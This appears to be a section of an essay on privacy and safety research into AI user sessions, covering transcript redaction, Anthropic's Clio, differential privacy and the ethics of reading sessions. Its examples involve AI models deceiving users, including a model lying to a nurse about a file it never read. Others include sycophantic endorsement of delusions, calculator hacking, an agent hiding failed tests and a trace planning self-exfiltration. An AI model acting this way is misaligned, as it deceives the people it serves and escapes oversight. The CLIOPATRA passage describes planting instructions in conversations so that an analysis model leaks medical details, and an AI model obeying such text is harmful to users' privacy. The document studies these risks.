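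Users also become easier to identify as details accumulate. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in one film forum on Reddit with their comments in others. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were right, they correctly matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Long agentic sessions are therefore probably the hardest to de-identify.

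The usual de-identification tools look for names, places, dates and similar items. Wen and Li ran one such tool, Microsoft's Presidio, on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model could still name the person in 85.3% of the interviews. A job, a project and a period of time were often enough to identify someone without any names. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, but several models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

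*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several anonymization methods on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had identified. Three models then tried to re-identify each redacted version. To measure how useful the redacted interviews still were for research, the researchers checked how many combinations of facts a reader could recover, such as a person's background together with an opinion they expressed.

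| Method | People still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the team's own method | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

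AURA first uses a web-search agent to look for details that could identify the interviewee. A language model then masks the risky passages and writes several possible replacements. The software picks the safest version, breaking ties by how much information each one keeps. This is better than masking names. AURA preserves the gist of an interview, which is enough for studying opinions about AI, but a researcher who studies deception needs the model's exact words, and rewriting a trace changes them.

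### Redacting the nurse's session in stages

Suppose the nurse's trace reads: "The rota failed to open. The user is anxious about her epilepsy. I will tell her the dates match." The table shows what happens as the company removes more of the session. Each row also includes the removals in the rows above it.

| What the company removes or changes | Who might still recognise her | What a researcher can still show |
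|---|---|---|
| Names, account number and hospital | Her manager, her colleagues and anyone else with the letter | The lie, its likely motive and whether the dates really matched |
| True dates, all shifted by the same number of days | Anyone who has the rota and compares the gaps between shifts | The same |
| The letter and the rota | Someone who knows that a nurse with epilepsy disputed her dismissal | The lie and its likely motive |
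| The sentence about epilepsy | Perhaps a close colleague | That the model knew the file had failed and gave an answer anyway |
| Everything except a one-line verdict | Almost certainly nobody | That someone once judged the answer to be a lie |

The researcher can remove the names without losing anything useful, but the people most likely to use the session against the nurse could still identify her. Shifting all the dates by the same amount hides the real dates and preserves any mismatch between the letter and the rota, but it also preserves the pattern of her absences, which the hospital could recognise.

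Deleting both documents protects her much more. The failed tool call, the trace and the answer still show that the model claimed to have checked a file it never read. But the researcher can no longer tell whether the dates matched, and therefore can't tell whether the lie could have lost her an appeal.

After the next step, the trace reads: "The rota failed to open. I will tell her the dates match." This still suggests that the model deceived her, but a sceptic could now argue that it had become confused and believed it could check the dates from the letter alone. The removed sentence made that less likely, because it suggested that the model chose its answer to calm her down. Her health information is therefore part of the evidence that the deception was deliberate. It also matters for the fix, because a model that lies to comfort people may need different training from one that lies to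 hide a failed tool call.

The company could write "a health condition" instead of "epilepsy". This would keep most of the motive and make her harder to recognise, though the phrase would still be health data if someone recognised her. "A personal worry" would reveal even less, but readers would have to trust that the researcher had summarised it fairly.

For publication, the researchers may do better to invent a different user with a different illness and a broken file, and run the model on that. If it lies again for the same reason, they can publish the whole trace. If it doesn't, they have learned that the lie depended on something in the real session, but they still have no trace they can safely publish.

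### k-anonymity and differential privacy

Computer scientists have developed formal definitions of privacy that don't depend on guessing which words are risky. The two best-known definitions work well for tables and statistics, but neither offers a way to produce a transcript that is both faithful and safe.

A table is k-anonymous if every combination of potentially identifying details in it belongs to at least *k* people. With *k* = 10, someone who knows a nurse's job, region and age group could narrow the table down to no fewer than ten people. The table can still reveal private facts that everyone in such a group shares. If all ten had lost their jobs, that person would learn that the nurse had too.

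To make a table k-anonymous, someone first has to decide which columns an attacker might know. In a transcript, a colleague might recognise any phrase. For the nurse's session to have *k* = 10, nine other sessions would need to match it in every such phrase. The company could achieve that only by replacing all ten transcripts with a general description such as "a health worker asked about a dispute with an employer".

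Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains the nurse's data and the other doesn't. A randomised method *M* satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people more. With ε = 1, including the nurse can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

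This works very well for counts. Suppose the AI lied to 2,000 users about a file, and the company counts each user once. With ε = 1, the company could add random noise that is smaller than about 3 in 95% of cases and publish the result. The figure would be accurate enough for almost any purpose, and nobody could tell from it whether the nurse was among the 2,000.

Lermen and colleagues argue that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and don't account for attacks by language models. The criticism is fair for k-anonymity, which depends on what the attacker knows, but not for differential privacy, which holds whatever the attacker knows or can infer. Differential privacy is unsuitable for publishing one person's transcript for a different reason. A strong guarantee requires the output to look almost the same whether she wrote about her dismissal or asked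 for a soup recipe, which is impossible if the transcript is faithful.

Some methods weaken the condition by protecting each word separately. Li and colleagues tested one of these, DP-MLM, which uses a language model to replace words partly at random. At ε = 10 per word, the attackers identified none of the 53 people, but readers could recover none of the information. The formal guarantee is weak even at this setting, because changing one word can make a given output up to 22,000 times as likely, and this limit grows with each additional word changed. At ε = 140, readers could recover 59.3% of the information, and the attackers identified between four and ten people.

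AURA did better on both measures than DP-MLM at that setting, but it has no guarantee. It worked against three specific models, and attackers are improving quickly. On Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people using web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. A company can delete an internal copy when a stronger model appears, but it can't take back a published transcript.

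## Analysis that shows researchers only group results

A company can avoid the difficulty of redacting transcripts by not showing them to researchers. In aggregate analysis, software reads the sessions, and researchers see only a description of each group of sessions and the number of sessions in it. They might learn that in 500 of 250,000 sessions a model claimed to have read a file it couldn't open, without learning that one of those sessions was the nurse's. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

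### How Clio groups sessions

Clio first has a model answer set questions about each session (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). For the nurse's session, the answer to "What did the user want?" might be "The user asked for help checking dates in an employment dispute". The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details.

Software then converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a second model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model, the privacy auditor, removes any group whose description could identify someone. If a question has a fixed list of possible answers, the software just counts how often each one occurs.

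Tamkin and colleagues tested these safeguards on 5,000 conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations and none of the group descriptions. These figures depend on the auditor's accuracy, which was about 98% on 1,237 test examples. Staff also read 200 real conversations to check the summaries, so validating even this method required some human reading.

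### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. A Stanford laboratory studied how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). None was mainly about misaligned behaviour.

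Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford's and Oxford's came from the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR's from the coding agent Claude Code. All the users had Free, Pro or Max accounts, as Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the Claude Code users had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The appendix mentions no such limit for Claude.ai, so the Stanford and Oxford samples may have included people who had opted out.

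The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approved them. Anthropic's staff ran the analysis and read every group description before sharing it. They changed or removed a small fraction of the descriptions.

| Study | Groups altered or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

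When a description revealed misuse of Claude, Anthropic redacted it only if it showed how users had got around the company's safeguards. Anthropic also removed all the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. The percentages leave out that question.

The researchers are allowed to publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, which is more freedom than an internal team usually has. But Anthropic's staff made the final decision about which data to share. That would matter more in a study of misaligned behaviour, because the company would be deciding which descriptions of its own model's faults outsiders could see.

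### What the privacy audit covered

Anthropic gave the group descriptions to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, whose red team (people hired to attack a system) had two weeks to identify users. The team had $1,000 in Claude credits and could ask for more. The team identified no users. It linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software, but it couldn't connect the project to any person. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

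This is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to find the nurse from the published descriptions, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's employees could learn. The company's threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand, covers a skilled outsider working from published data and public information. It explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool, its general handling of user data and the security of its servers.

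Clio can hide users' identities in one study and reveal them in another, depending on its settings. Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic's safety staff used it to look for people breaking the company's rules, the staff switched off the minimum group size and the privacy auditor, and could link results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff could see these results. The results helped them find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam.

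### An attack with planted conversations

The threat model also discounts an attacker who plants conversations in the data. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built this attack and tested it on their own copy of Clio. They invented 100 medical conversations and mixed them with 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat collection. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

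Suppose Clio drops groups of fewer than 50. The attacker writes 49 conversations that mention the known details. Clio will probably group them with the target's conversation, which brings the group to exactly 50. The planted conversations also contain instructions for Clio's models to repeat the medical details. If this works, the published description names the disease.

When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details. A more cautious version, which answered only when a description named a disease, gave an answer for 17% of targets and was right every time. The attack became much harder as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious version found the disease for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

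Annamalai and colleagues gave the privacy auditor 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the highest privacy rating, partly because they contained no names or places. The auditor checked for details that would identify someone to a stranger, but an attacker who already knows the target needs much less information.

Even without an attack, the summaries of single conversations often kept sensitive details. The disease remained in 49% of the Claude model's summaries. A summary on the company's servers could therefore mention the nurse's epilepsy even if no researcher ever saw it.

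Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and the planted ones would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance.

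Anthropic has the better argument about attacks on one person. An attacker can plant thousands of conversations but can't force the target's conversation into the sample. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack on the nurse's only session will fail at least 99.9% of the time. This protection disappears if the company analyses every session, as a safety monitor might. Human reviewers may also miss the stolen information, because Annamalai and colleagues built a version of the attack that disguises it as a harmless request to write a paper about covid-19 and another disease.

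### A version with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result, offers a stronger defence. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio that is built around it. The system adds random noise when it forms the groups and measures their sizes, and again when it chooses keywords for each group from a fixed list. The model that writes the description receives only these keywords, so it can't copy a sentence from the nurse's letter.

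The privacy protections make the analysis miss topics. At the weakest privacy setting, the descriptions covered 72% of the topics that a version without these protections had found. At the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Another language model rated the private descriptions above the ordinary ones in most comparisons, but it gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5, so the comparisons are weak evidence that the private descriptions were useful.

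Annamalai and colleagues also attacked this system, using Claude models and a privacy setting too weak for most real uses. The cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. However, the privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations gets less protection. Liu and colleagues note that protecting the published summaries does not reduce the risks of collecting the conversations in one place.

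### How a minimum group size hides rare faults

A fault that occurs three times in 100,000 sessions would appear an average of 7.5 times in a sample of 250,000. If Clio drops groups smaller than 50, the researchers will never see the fault. Even with a minimum of ten, the sample would contain too few cases about 78% of the time.

The table applies a minimum of 50 to the rates that OpenAI measured for two kinds of dishonesty, treating each reply as a separate session.

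| Fault | Cases per 100,000 | Expected in 250,000 sessions | Sessions needed to expect 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools, GPT-5.4 | 206.8 | 517 | 24,000 |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 | 35.2 | 88 | 142,000 |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.2 | 11.0 | 27.5 | 455,000 |
| An invented rare fault | 3 | 7.5 | 1.7 million |

Aggregate analysis could therefore have detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 but might have missed it in GPT-5.2, when a warning would have been more useful. These figures also assume that Clio puts every case in the same group. If it sorts by topic, it may group the nurse's session with other employment disputes and a lie about a broken tax spreadsheet with tax questions. Anthropic sometimes merges groups that are too small, which could hide a rare fault in a broader description.

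Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Anthropic intends to raise the minimum group size, which would protect users better but also hide more faults.

A larger sample helps up to a point. Analysing 1.7 million conversations would cost roughly $800 at the prices Tamkin and colleagues give, $48.81 per 100,000. But a fault that occurs once in ten million sessions would need a sample of 500 million, and every increase means the software processes more people's sessions.

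If researchers already know which fault they want to count, differential privacy may work better than a minimum group size. The company could ask a yes-or-no question about each session and publish the total with a little random noise added. With the noise level described earlier, a true count of seven would usually appear as a number between four and ten. That is enough to show that the fault exists, while revealing almost nothing about any one user. But the total doesn't show what caused the fault, and this method can't find faults that nobody thought to ask about.

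Aggregate analysis is much more informative about common problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to study cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but a sample that large could still contain hundreds of examples. Clio's descriptions were specific enough to be useful. In some, Claude had endorsed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". The descriptions also included short phrases attributed to users, such as "you know better than me", so Clio doesn't always remove people's wording when it removes their identities.

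### Questions that find too many problems

Aggregate analysis can also make a model look worse than it is. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model answering the question will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic warned its partners about this and recommended including an option such as "nothing notable".

Clio's prompts add to the problem by telling the model that names the groups to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps safety staff notice real dangers, but it can also lead the model to label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic strongly advises against using open-ended groups to measure how often a harm occurs. Two runs on the same data can also produce different groups.

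A yes-or-no question avoids some of this but can still produce false alarms. Suppose a model grader wrongly reports a lie in 1% of honest sessions. In a sample of 250,000, it would produce about 2,500 false reports alongside seven or eight real ones. The false reports would far exceed the minimum group size, and researchers who can't open the sessions might believe they had found a common form of deception.

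The pilot's checks were too limited to rule out such errors. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Stanford team tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first, the model agreed with the researchers 56% of the time. The team revised the questions until the model agreed every time on the same ten conversations, which is little evidence that the questions would work on the next 250,000. Anthropic found that some of its partners' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

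The 2024 accuracy figures don't settle this either, because they concern conversation topics. Anthropic says nobody should cite them to support judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings.

### Checking results without reading every session

A better test would use sessions with known answers. Before a study, the company could invent 200 sessions in which the model lies about an error involving a file and 200 in which it honestly reports the same error, then count how many the grader classifies correctly. Tamkin and colleagues tested how well Clio sorts conversations by topic in a similar way, using almost 20,000 invented conversations. Clio put 94% of ordinary conversations in the right category but only 84% of those on harmful subjects. Invented sessions may be easier to judge than real ones, so a good score would be necessary but wouldn't be enough to show that the grader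 is accurate on real sessions.

Researchers could also limit what the grader reads. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, searched only models' replies for eight risky behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or promising always to agree with the user. The researchers trained a simple classifier on replies to invented prompts, then had a language model judge the replies the classifier selected. On a separate set labelled by one person, 86% of the flags were correct and the system found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. These behaviours were more common in that set than they would be in ordinary traffic, so more of the flags would probably be wrong in real use.

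This works when the risk is clear from the reply alone. To detect the lie to the nurse, a grader would also need the failed tool call and the trace, but not her letter or spreadsheet.

Rare faults eventually require someone to look at individual sessions. If a grader catches every real case of the three-in-100,000 fault and wrongly flags one honest session in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 would give researchers about 33 sessions to check, and nobody would read the rest. Reviewers could start with the tool call, the trace and the answer, and ask the user's permission before opening anything else. Unlike in aggregate analysis, the company would have to keep each flag linked to its session until the review ended, so it would need to restrict access as strictly as Anthropic does for its safety investigations.

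### Whether a machine reading a session is an intrusion

All of these methods require software to read the sessions of people who may never have agreed to it. One view is that this does not harm them. The nurse had already given her letter to a language model, and if a second model reads it and adds one to a total, no person learns anything about her. People accept spam filters that read their email for much the same reason. The protests against Evernote were about employees reading notes that the company's software was already processing.

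The opposite view is that privacy also depends on how an organisation can use the data it collects. The company could store a grader's notes about the nurse, act on them or give them to a court. Machine reading also removes a practical limit on surveillance. No company could pay people to read 100 million sessions a day, but at Clio's 2024 prices, software could read that many for about $49,000. People who know this may confide less, even if no employee reads their sessions. Tamkin and colleagues themselves warn that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. European data protection law applies whether or not a person sees the data.

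The first view is convincing only if the company keeps nothing about the individual after the count. If it deletes the answer about the nurse's session as soon as the total is updated, she has lost very little, though she may still reasonably want to be asked. If it keeps the answer under her account, or if a flag allows an employee to open her session, the automated analysis is the first stage of a human inspection and needs the same justification.

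## Weighing safety value against privacy

Suppose a model grader flags the nurse's session, and a researcher wants to open it to find out why the model lied. Nobody has asked her permission. The best argument for letting him read it anyway appeals to public safety, and it has four premises:

- A company that releases a model to the public owes the public a search for serious faults in it.
- Some of these faults show only in real sessions.
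- Safeguards can make the cost to each user small.
- People should accept a small cost to prevent grave harm to others.

These premises are all partly true, but a company that relies on them can easily claim more than they support. If they were entirely true, they would seem to allow the company to read the sessions it needs without asking each user.

### The duty of easy rescue

The premise about small sacrifices comes from moral philosophy. In Peter Singer's example, someone walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Wading in would only muddy his clothes, so he clearly ought to do it. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, generalize from this example that if an action requires little sacrifice from one person and greatly benefits another, the first person ought to do it.

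They extend the rule to groups. They argue that if everyone could end the blood shortage by posting a few millilitres of blood, and could do so easily, everyone ought to. They think medical records are similar. For example, a study of the side effects of statins needs data from many patients, burdens each of them very little and can benefit them all. They would therefore let ethics committees approve studies of records without consent if the risk to patients is minimal.

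Doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health authorities, often without the patient's consent. WHO (2017), in its guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance, holds that people are obliged to contribute when the authorities need complete data and have protections in place, because everyone is likely to benefit. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI sessions, since researchers learn little from a single session but can study thousands to find a fault that will harm the next user.

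### Whether a company has this duty

The comparison with public health is weaker on the question of who does the watching. *Strengthening Global Public Health Surveillance through Data and Benefit Sharing* (2018) justifies surveillance without consent by a government's responsibility to protect the public's health, and adds that the government must use the data only for public health. An AI company sells the product it is watching, can profit from the same sessions in other ways, and doesn't answer to voters.

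Only the AI company can search user sessions for misaligned reasoning, because it holds the logs. It also created the risk by releasing the model. A carmaker has to investigate reports of failing brakes even though it profits from selling cars, and an AI company seems to have much the same duty. But that duty covers only serious faults, not making answers more pleasant or satisfying a researcher's curiosity.

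WHO doesn't ask for research-style ethical review of public health surveillance itself, but it wants agencies to share surveillance data only with research projects that an ethics committee or similar body has approved. By analogy, a company could search for dangerous faults as part of its routine monitoring, but it would need separate approval to use its findings in a paper on why models deceive people.

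### Whether the search needs real sessions

OpenAI's comparison of private and public conversations supports using private sessions much more strongly for agentic work than for ordinary chat. A company therefore needs a separate justification for each fault it wants to study in private sessions.

Public health agencies face the same problem when they test sewage for pathogens, since they can't ask every household for consent. *Operational criteria for the ethical justification of wastewater surveillance* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that being able to detect a pathogen doesn't make the testing worthwhile. One programme in residential halls paused after its weekly sewage results lagged behind the saliva tests that residents already had to take. Similarly, opening the nurse's session adds little if employees' sessions or invented broken files reveal the same lie that the model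 told her.

Sun and colleagues also warn against taking the aim of surveillance for granted, because every other value then looks like an obstacle to it. They insist that doing no surveillance must remain a legitimate choice.

A company is badly placed to make that choice alone. It already has the sessions, so reading them takes little time or money, while inventing good tests and paying volunteers takes more of both. Its users bear most of the loss of privacy. Even honest staff may start to call private data necessary when it is only convenient. The company may also prefer not to look when a discovery could delay a launch. For riskier studies of medical records, Porsdam Mann and colleagues would leave the decision to a national authority accountable to elected officials. For chatbot sessions, the closest equivalent is an outside board with the power to refuse a study.

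### How small the cost is

Porsdam Mann and colleagues used US reports of large data breaches to estimate the risk to patients. They calculated that healthcare providers exposed the records of about one person in 5,000 each year, and only some of these people would have come to harm. An American's yearly chance of injury in a road accident was about 35 times higher. They also note that medical records are at risk whether or not researchers use them.

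However, this estimate leaves out data management companies, which were responsible for most of the breached records. With them included, the same reports show more than a million breached records a year, or about one for every 300 people. Porsdam Mann and colleagues exclude these companies because they don't carry out health research. But an AI company that stores millions of people's sessions arguably has more in common with them than with a clinic, and a research archive creates a second copy that could be stolen.

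*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) objects that breaches are only part of the harm. The nurse might feel ashamed that a stranger had read about her epilepsy and her dismissal, even if he told nobody. Research can also stigmatise a group without exposing any of its members, so de-identifying the sessions wouldn't prevent this. For example, if a study reported that people with a certain mental illness are easily misled by chatbots, an employer might think less of everyone who has it.

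### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can violate those norms. On this view, reading someone's information can wrong them even if nothing leaks. As Porsdam Mann and colleagues note, patients properly share medical information with the professionals who treat them, while privacy keeps it from their employers. Similarly, the fact that the nurse already gave the company her letter isn't enough to justify a researcher reading it. She gave it to a program to check some dates, and the researcher would be a new reader with a new purpose.

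The theory is hard to apply to chatbots because they are too new to have settled norms. A strict version of it would also forbid any new use of information, however valuable. Nissenbaum avoids this by allowing a new practice if it serves the values of the setting better than the old one.

People ask a chatbot for help because they want a true answer. Checking the failed tool call and the trace in the nurse's session serves that purpose, so it fits the setting even though it involves a new reader. Reading her whole letter does little for that purpose, and passing her details to an employer or an advertiser would work against it. The theory therefore supports narrow access much better than it supports a general ban or a general permission.

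### What people stop writing

People who expect someone to read their words may write less. Ploug cites studies in which 12% to 15% of patients withheld information from healthcare staff because of privacy concerns. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want wider access to records, but they report that about one patient in six takes steps such as avoiding care or giving false information. Surveillance also seems to affect what people read. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency.

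The evidence on chatbots is thinner. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) warns that users who are unsure about confidentiality censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses, but his study compares companies' policies and doesn't measure what people write. All five of the chatbot providers he examined reserve the right to have people read conversations, and only Google's Gemini warns users of this in the interface.

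People still confide in chatbots, but this proves little because many of them may not know that anyone could read what they write. An honest notice might make them hold back. This would also harm the research, because the sessions would no longer show how the model treats people with serious problems. A company can reduce this effect by promising narrow access and keeping the promise, but it shouldn't do so by keeping users uninformed.

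### How access spreads

Once a company builds a way to search and open sessions, other people will want to use it. Managers may want to know why customers leave, and police may want to know what a suspect wrote. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 such requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

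Safety research didn't cause this increase, and the number of users may have grown too. But a research archive gives both the authorities and people who sue the company more data to request.

WHO would normally allow police and security agencies access to identifiable health surveillance data only after due legal process, since people who fear the police may avoid doctors. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its research archive and also bar product and advertising staff from using it. Later management could reverse these rules, though, so keeping less data is still safer.

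### From a user's duty to a company's power

Ploug also disputes the duty itself. Singer's rule is about preventing harm, while Porsdam Mann and colleagues write about providing benefits, which demands far more. Ploug argues that under their wording, someone who sees a child happily bathing in a pond might have to buy the child an inflatable unicorn if it cost little and the child would love it.

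Safety research can meet this objection because it aims to prevent harm. But a study may find no problems, or the company may not fix the problems found. Ploug concludes that people have only an imperfect duty to help with research, meaning they should do some good but may choose how. The nurse could volunteer for a study or give money to a hospital instead.

A duty to rescue is also a poor fit for the user, because she is the person the model harmed. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* (2022) limits the duty to cases where nobody else is better able to help, and the company is almost always better able than she is to find its model's faults.

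Even if she had a duty, that wouldn't mean a company may enforce it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare research without consent to taxes, jury service and compulsory vaccination, but legislatures impose those burdens, and voters can remove the legislators. Ploug adds that a health record, unlike a tax payment, reveals something about the person it comes from. He also argues that an ethics committee can't know how much each person minds.

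There is a public safety answer to some of this. Users who refuse still benefit from the safer model, and if enough people refuse, researchers may miss a rare fault. This is a good reason to let software add the nurse's session to a total and then discard the session, which barely affects her, but a much weaker reason to let a person read what she confided. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves want researchers to ask for consent, where practicable, if a study carries more than minimal risk. They give mental health and fully identifiable data as examples of what can raise the risk, and chatbot sessions often contain both.

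### A proportionality test

Courts often use a proportionality test when a public aim conflicts with a right. Applied here, it would require the company to show that:

1. it has a legitimate aim
2. reading the session would help to achieve that aim (suitability)
3. no less intrusive method would work as well (necessity)
4. the likely gain outweighs the harm to the people concerned (balance)

If the company fails at any step, it shouldn't read the session. The GDPR's balancing test overlaps with much of this test, but this one is ethical, so it applies even where the law would allow the reading. Sun and colleagues would add public justification, by which they mean involving the affected people in the decision as well as informing them. A company could do this with a standing panel of users. The following five cases show how much the answer depends on the details.

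### An opted-in chat

The nurse has left the training setting on, and the company wants to know how often its model lies about files. The aim is legitimate and her session is relevant. Software can count the lies without anyone seeing her letter. The study passes all four steps if the company deletes the result for her session afterwards.

Researchers who want to know why the model lied may need someone to read the trace. A short extract without the user's name would probably be acceptable, provided the company has openly described such studies. Reading the whole session is not necessary, even though she has opted in, because the company can write to her and ask.

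### An opted-out chat flagged by software

Now suppose the nurse turned the setting off, and a monitor that checks all traffic flags the lie. The aim is the same and her session is just as useful. But she has told the company, as clearly as its settings allow, that she doesn't want it to use her chats to improve its models. Ploug's point about individual values applies strongly here, because the company doesn't have to guess what she wants.

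A researcher shouldn't read this session to study ordinary dishonesty, because opted-in sessions will contain plenty of similar lies. If the company suspects those sessions are unrepresentative, software can compare totals. An engineer could still look at the failed tool call to repair a fault that is harming users now. Christakis recommends separate controls for safety, analytics and training, which would let users see this difference before they choose. He also found that at least two providers treat a thumbs up or down as permission to use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out, but a click is far too weak a reason to ignore a refusal.

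### A business customer's coding session

When an AI company's coding agent may be hiding failed tests from a software firm's programmers, the case for studying real sessions is stronger than it is for ordinary chat, partly because a coding agent can do serious damage. But the sessions may contain trade secrets, passwords and the firm's customers' data, and the programmer who typed the requests may have had no say in the firm's contract with the AI company.

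The US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel programme, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, monitors the safety of medical products without collecting everyone's records in one place. It sends an analysis program to the organisations that hold the records, and they return summary counts and, where possible, only de-identified data. An AI company could similarly send its business customers a grader that runs on their own systems and reports how often the agent hid a failure. This is less intrusive than copying whole sessions to the AI company, so copying fails the necessity test in most cases. If the counts are alarming, the company can ask the customer for a few examples.

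### A teenager's confiding conversation

A 15-year-old tells a chatbot about self-harm over several weeks, and researchers want to know whether the model encourages teenagers to hide self-harm from adults, which is among the most important things they could study. WHO says public health surveillance should include vulnerable groups so that they benefit from it, but should not burden them unnecessarily. If a company left all teenagers out of its safety research, it would know less about them than about its other users, even though it could harm them most.

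A teenager may confide in a chatbot because nobody else will see the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents who link their account to their child's can't read the child's conversations, though the company may notify them about signs of acute distress. Giving a researcher more access than a parent would be strange. Asking for the parent's consent might also reveal what the teenager wanted to keep private.

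Software could count how often the model gives such advice and report only totals for large groups. Researchers could then study the replies in detail using invented teenagers, or older volunteers who look back on their own chats. Neither is as good as the real conversation, but on balance the possible harm to the child is serious enough to rule out reading it for research. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects that would bar training on the chats, strictly limit storage and minimize human review. This would suit the teenager well if it still allowed the anonymous count.

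### A lone sign of a catastrophic fault

In one session, a model's trace appears to describe a plan to copy the model to an outside server and hide the evidence. The user has opted out. If the plan is real, the company may have very little time to act, and this session may be its only evidence.

The company should first try to reproduce the behaviour with an invented prompt, if that would take only minutes or hours. If it can't, two authorised people should read the relevant passage, then whatever else they need to understand it. The possible harm in this case is so great that even a small chance of it outweighs one person's loss of privacy. The company should record who read what, tell an outside reviewer promptly, and tell the user afterwards. Christakis wants companies to notify users, where feasible, when someone escalates their conversation for review.

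This exception is defensible only if companies use it rarely. On a service with 100 million sessions a day, a detector that wrongly flags one session in 10,000 would send 10,000 sessions a day to human readers, which would be mass inspection. Companies should define catastrophic faults narrowly in advance and publish how often they open sessions under the exception.

### Incidental findings

A reviewer who opens a session to study the model may learn something urgent about the user. Medical researchers call such a discovery an incidental finding, as when a brain scan for a memory study shows a tumour.

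Views on what researchers owe people in such cases have changed as treatment has improved. Early in the HIV epidemic, when doctors had no treatment to offer, ethicists accepted surveys that tested people's blood without telling them the results. WHO notes that guidelines now recommend giving results to people who consent and referring them to care. WHO considers whether telling someone is feasible, whether anyone can act on the information and how much the person would benefit.

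By this standard, the company should tell the nurse that the model never read her rota, because she may still be able to appeal. Software could send that message without anyone reading her letter.

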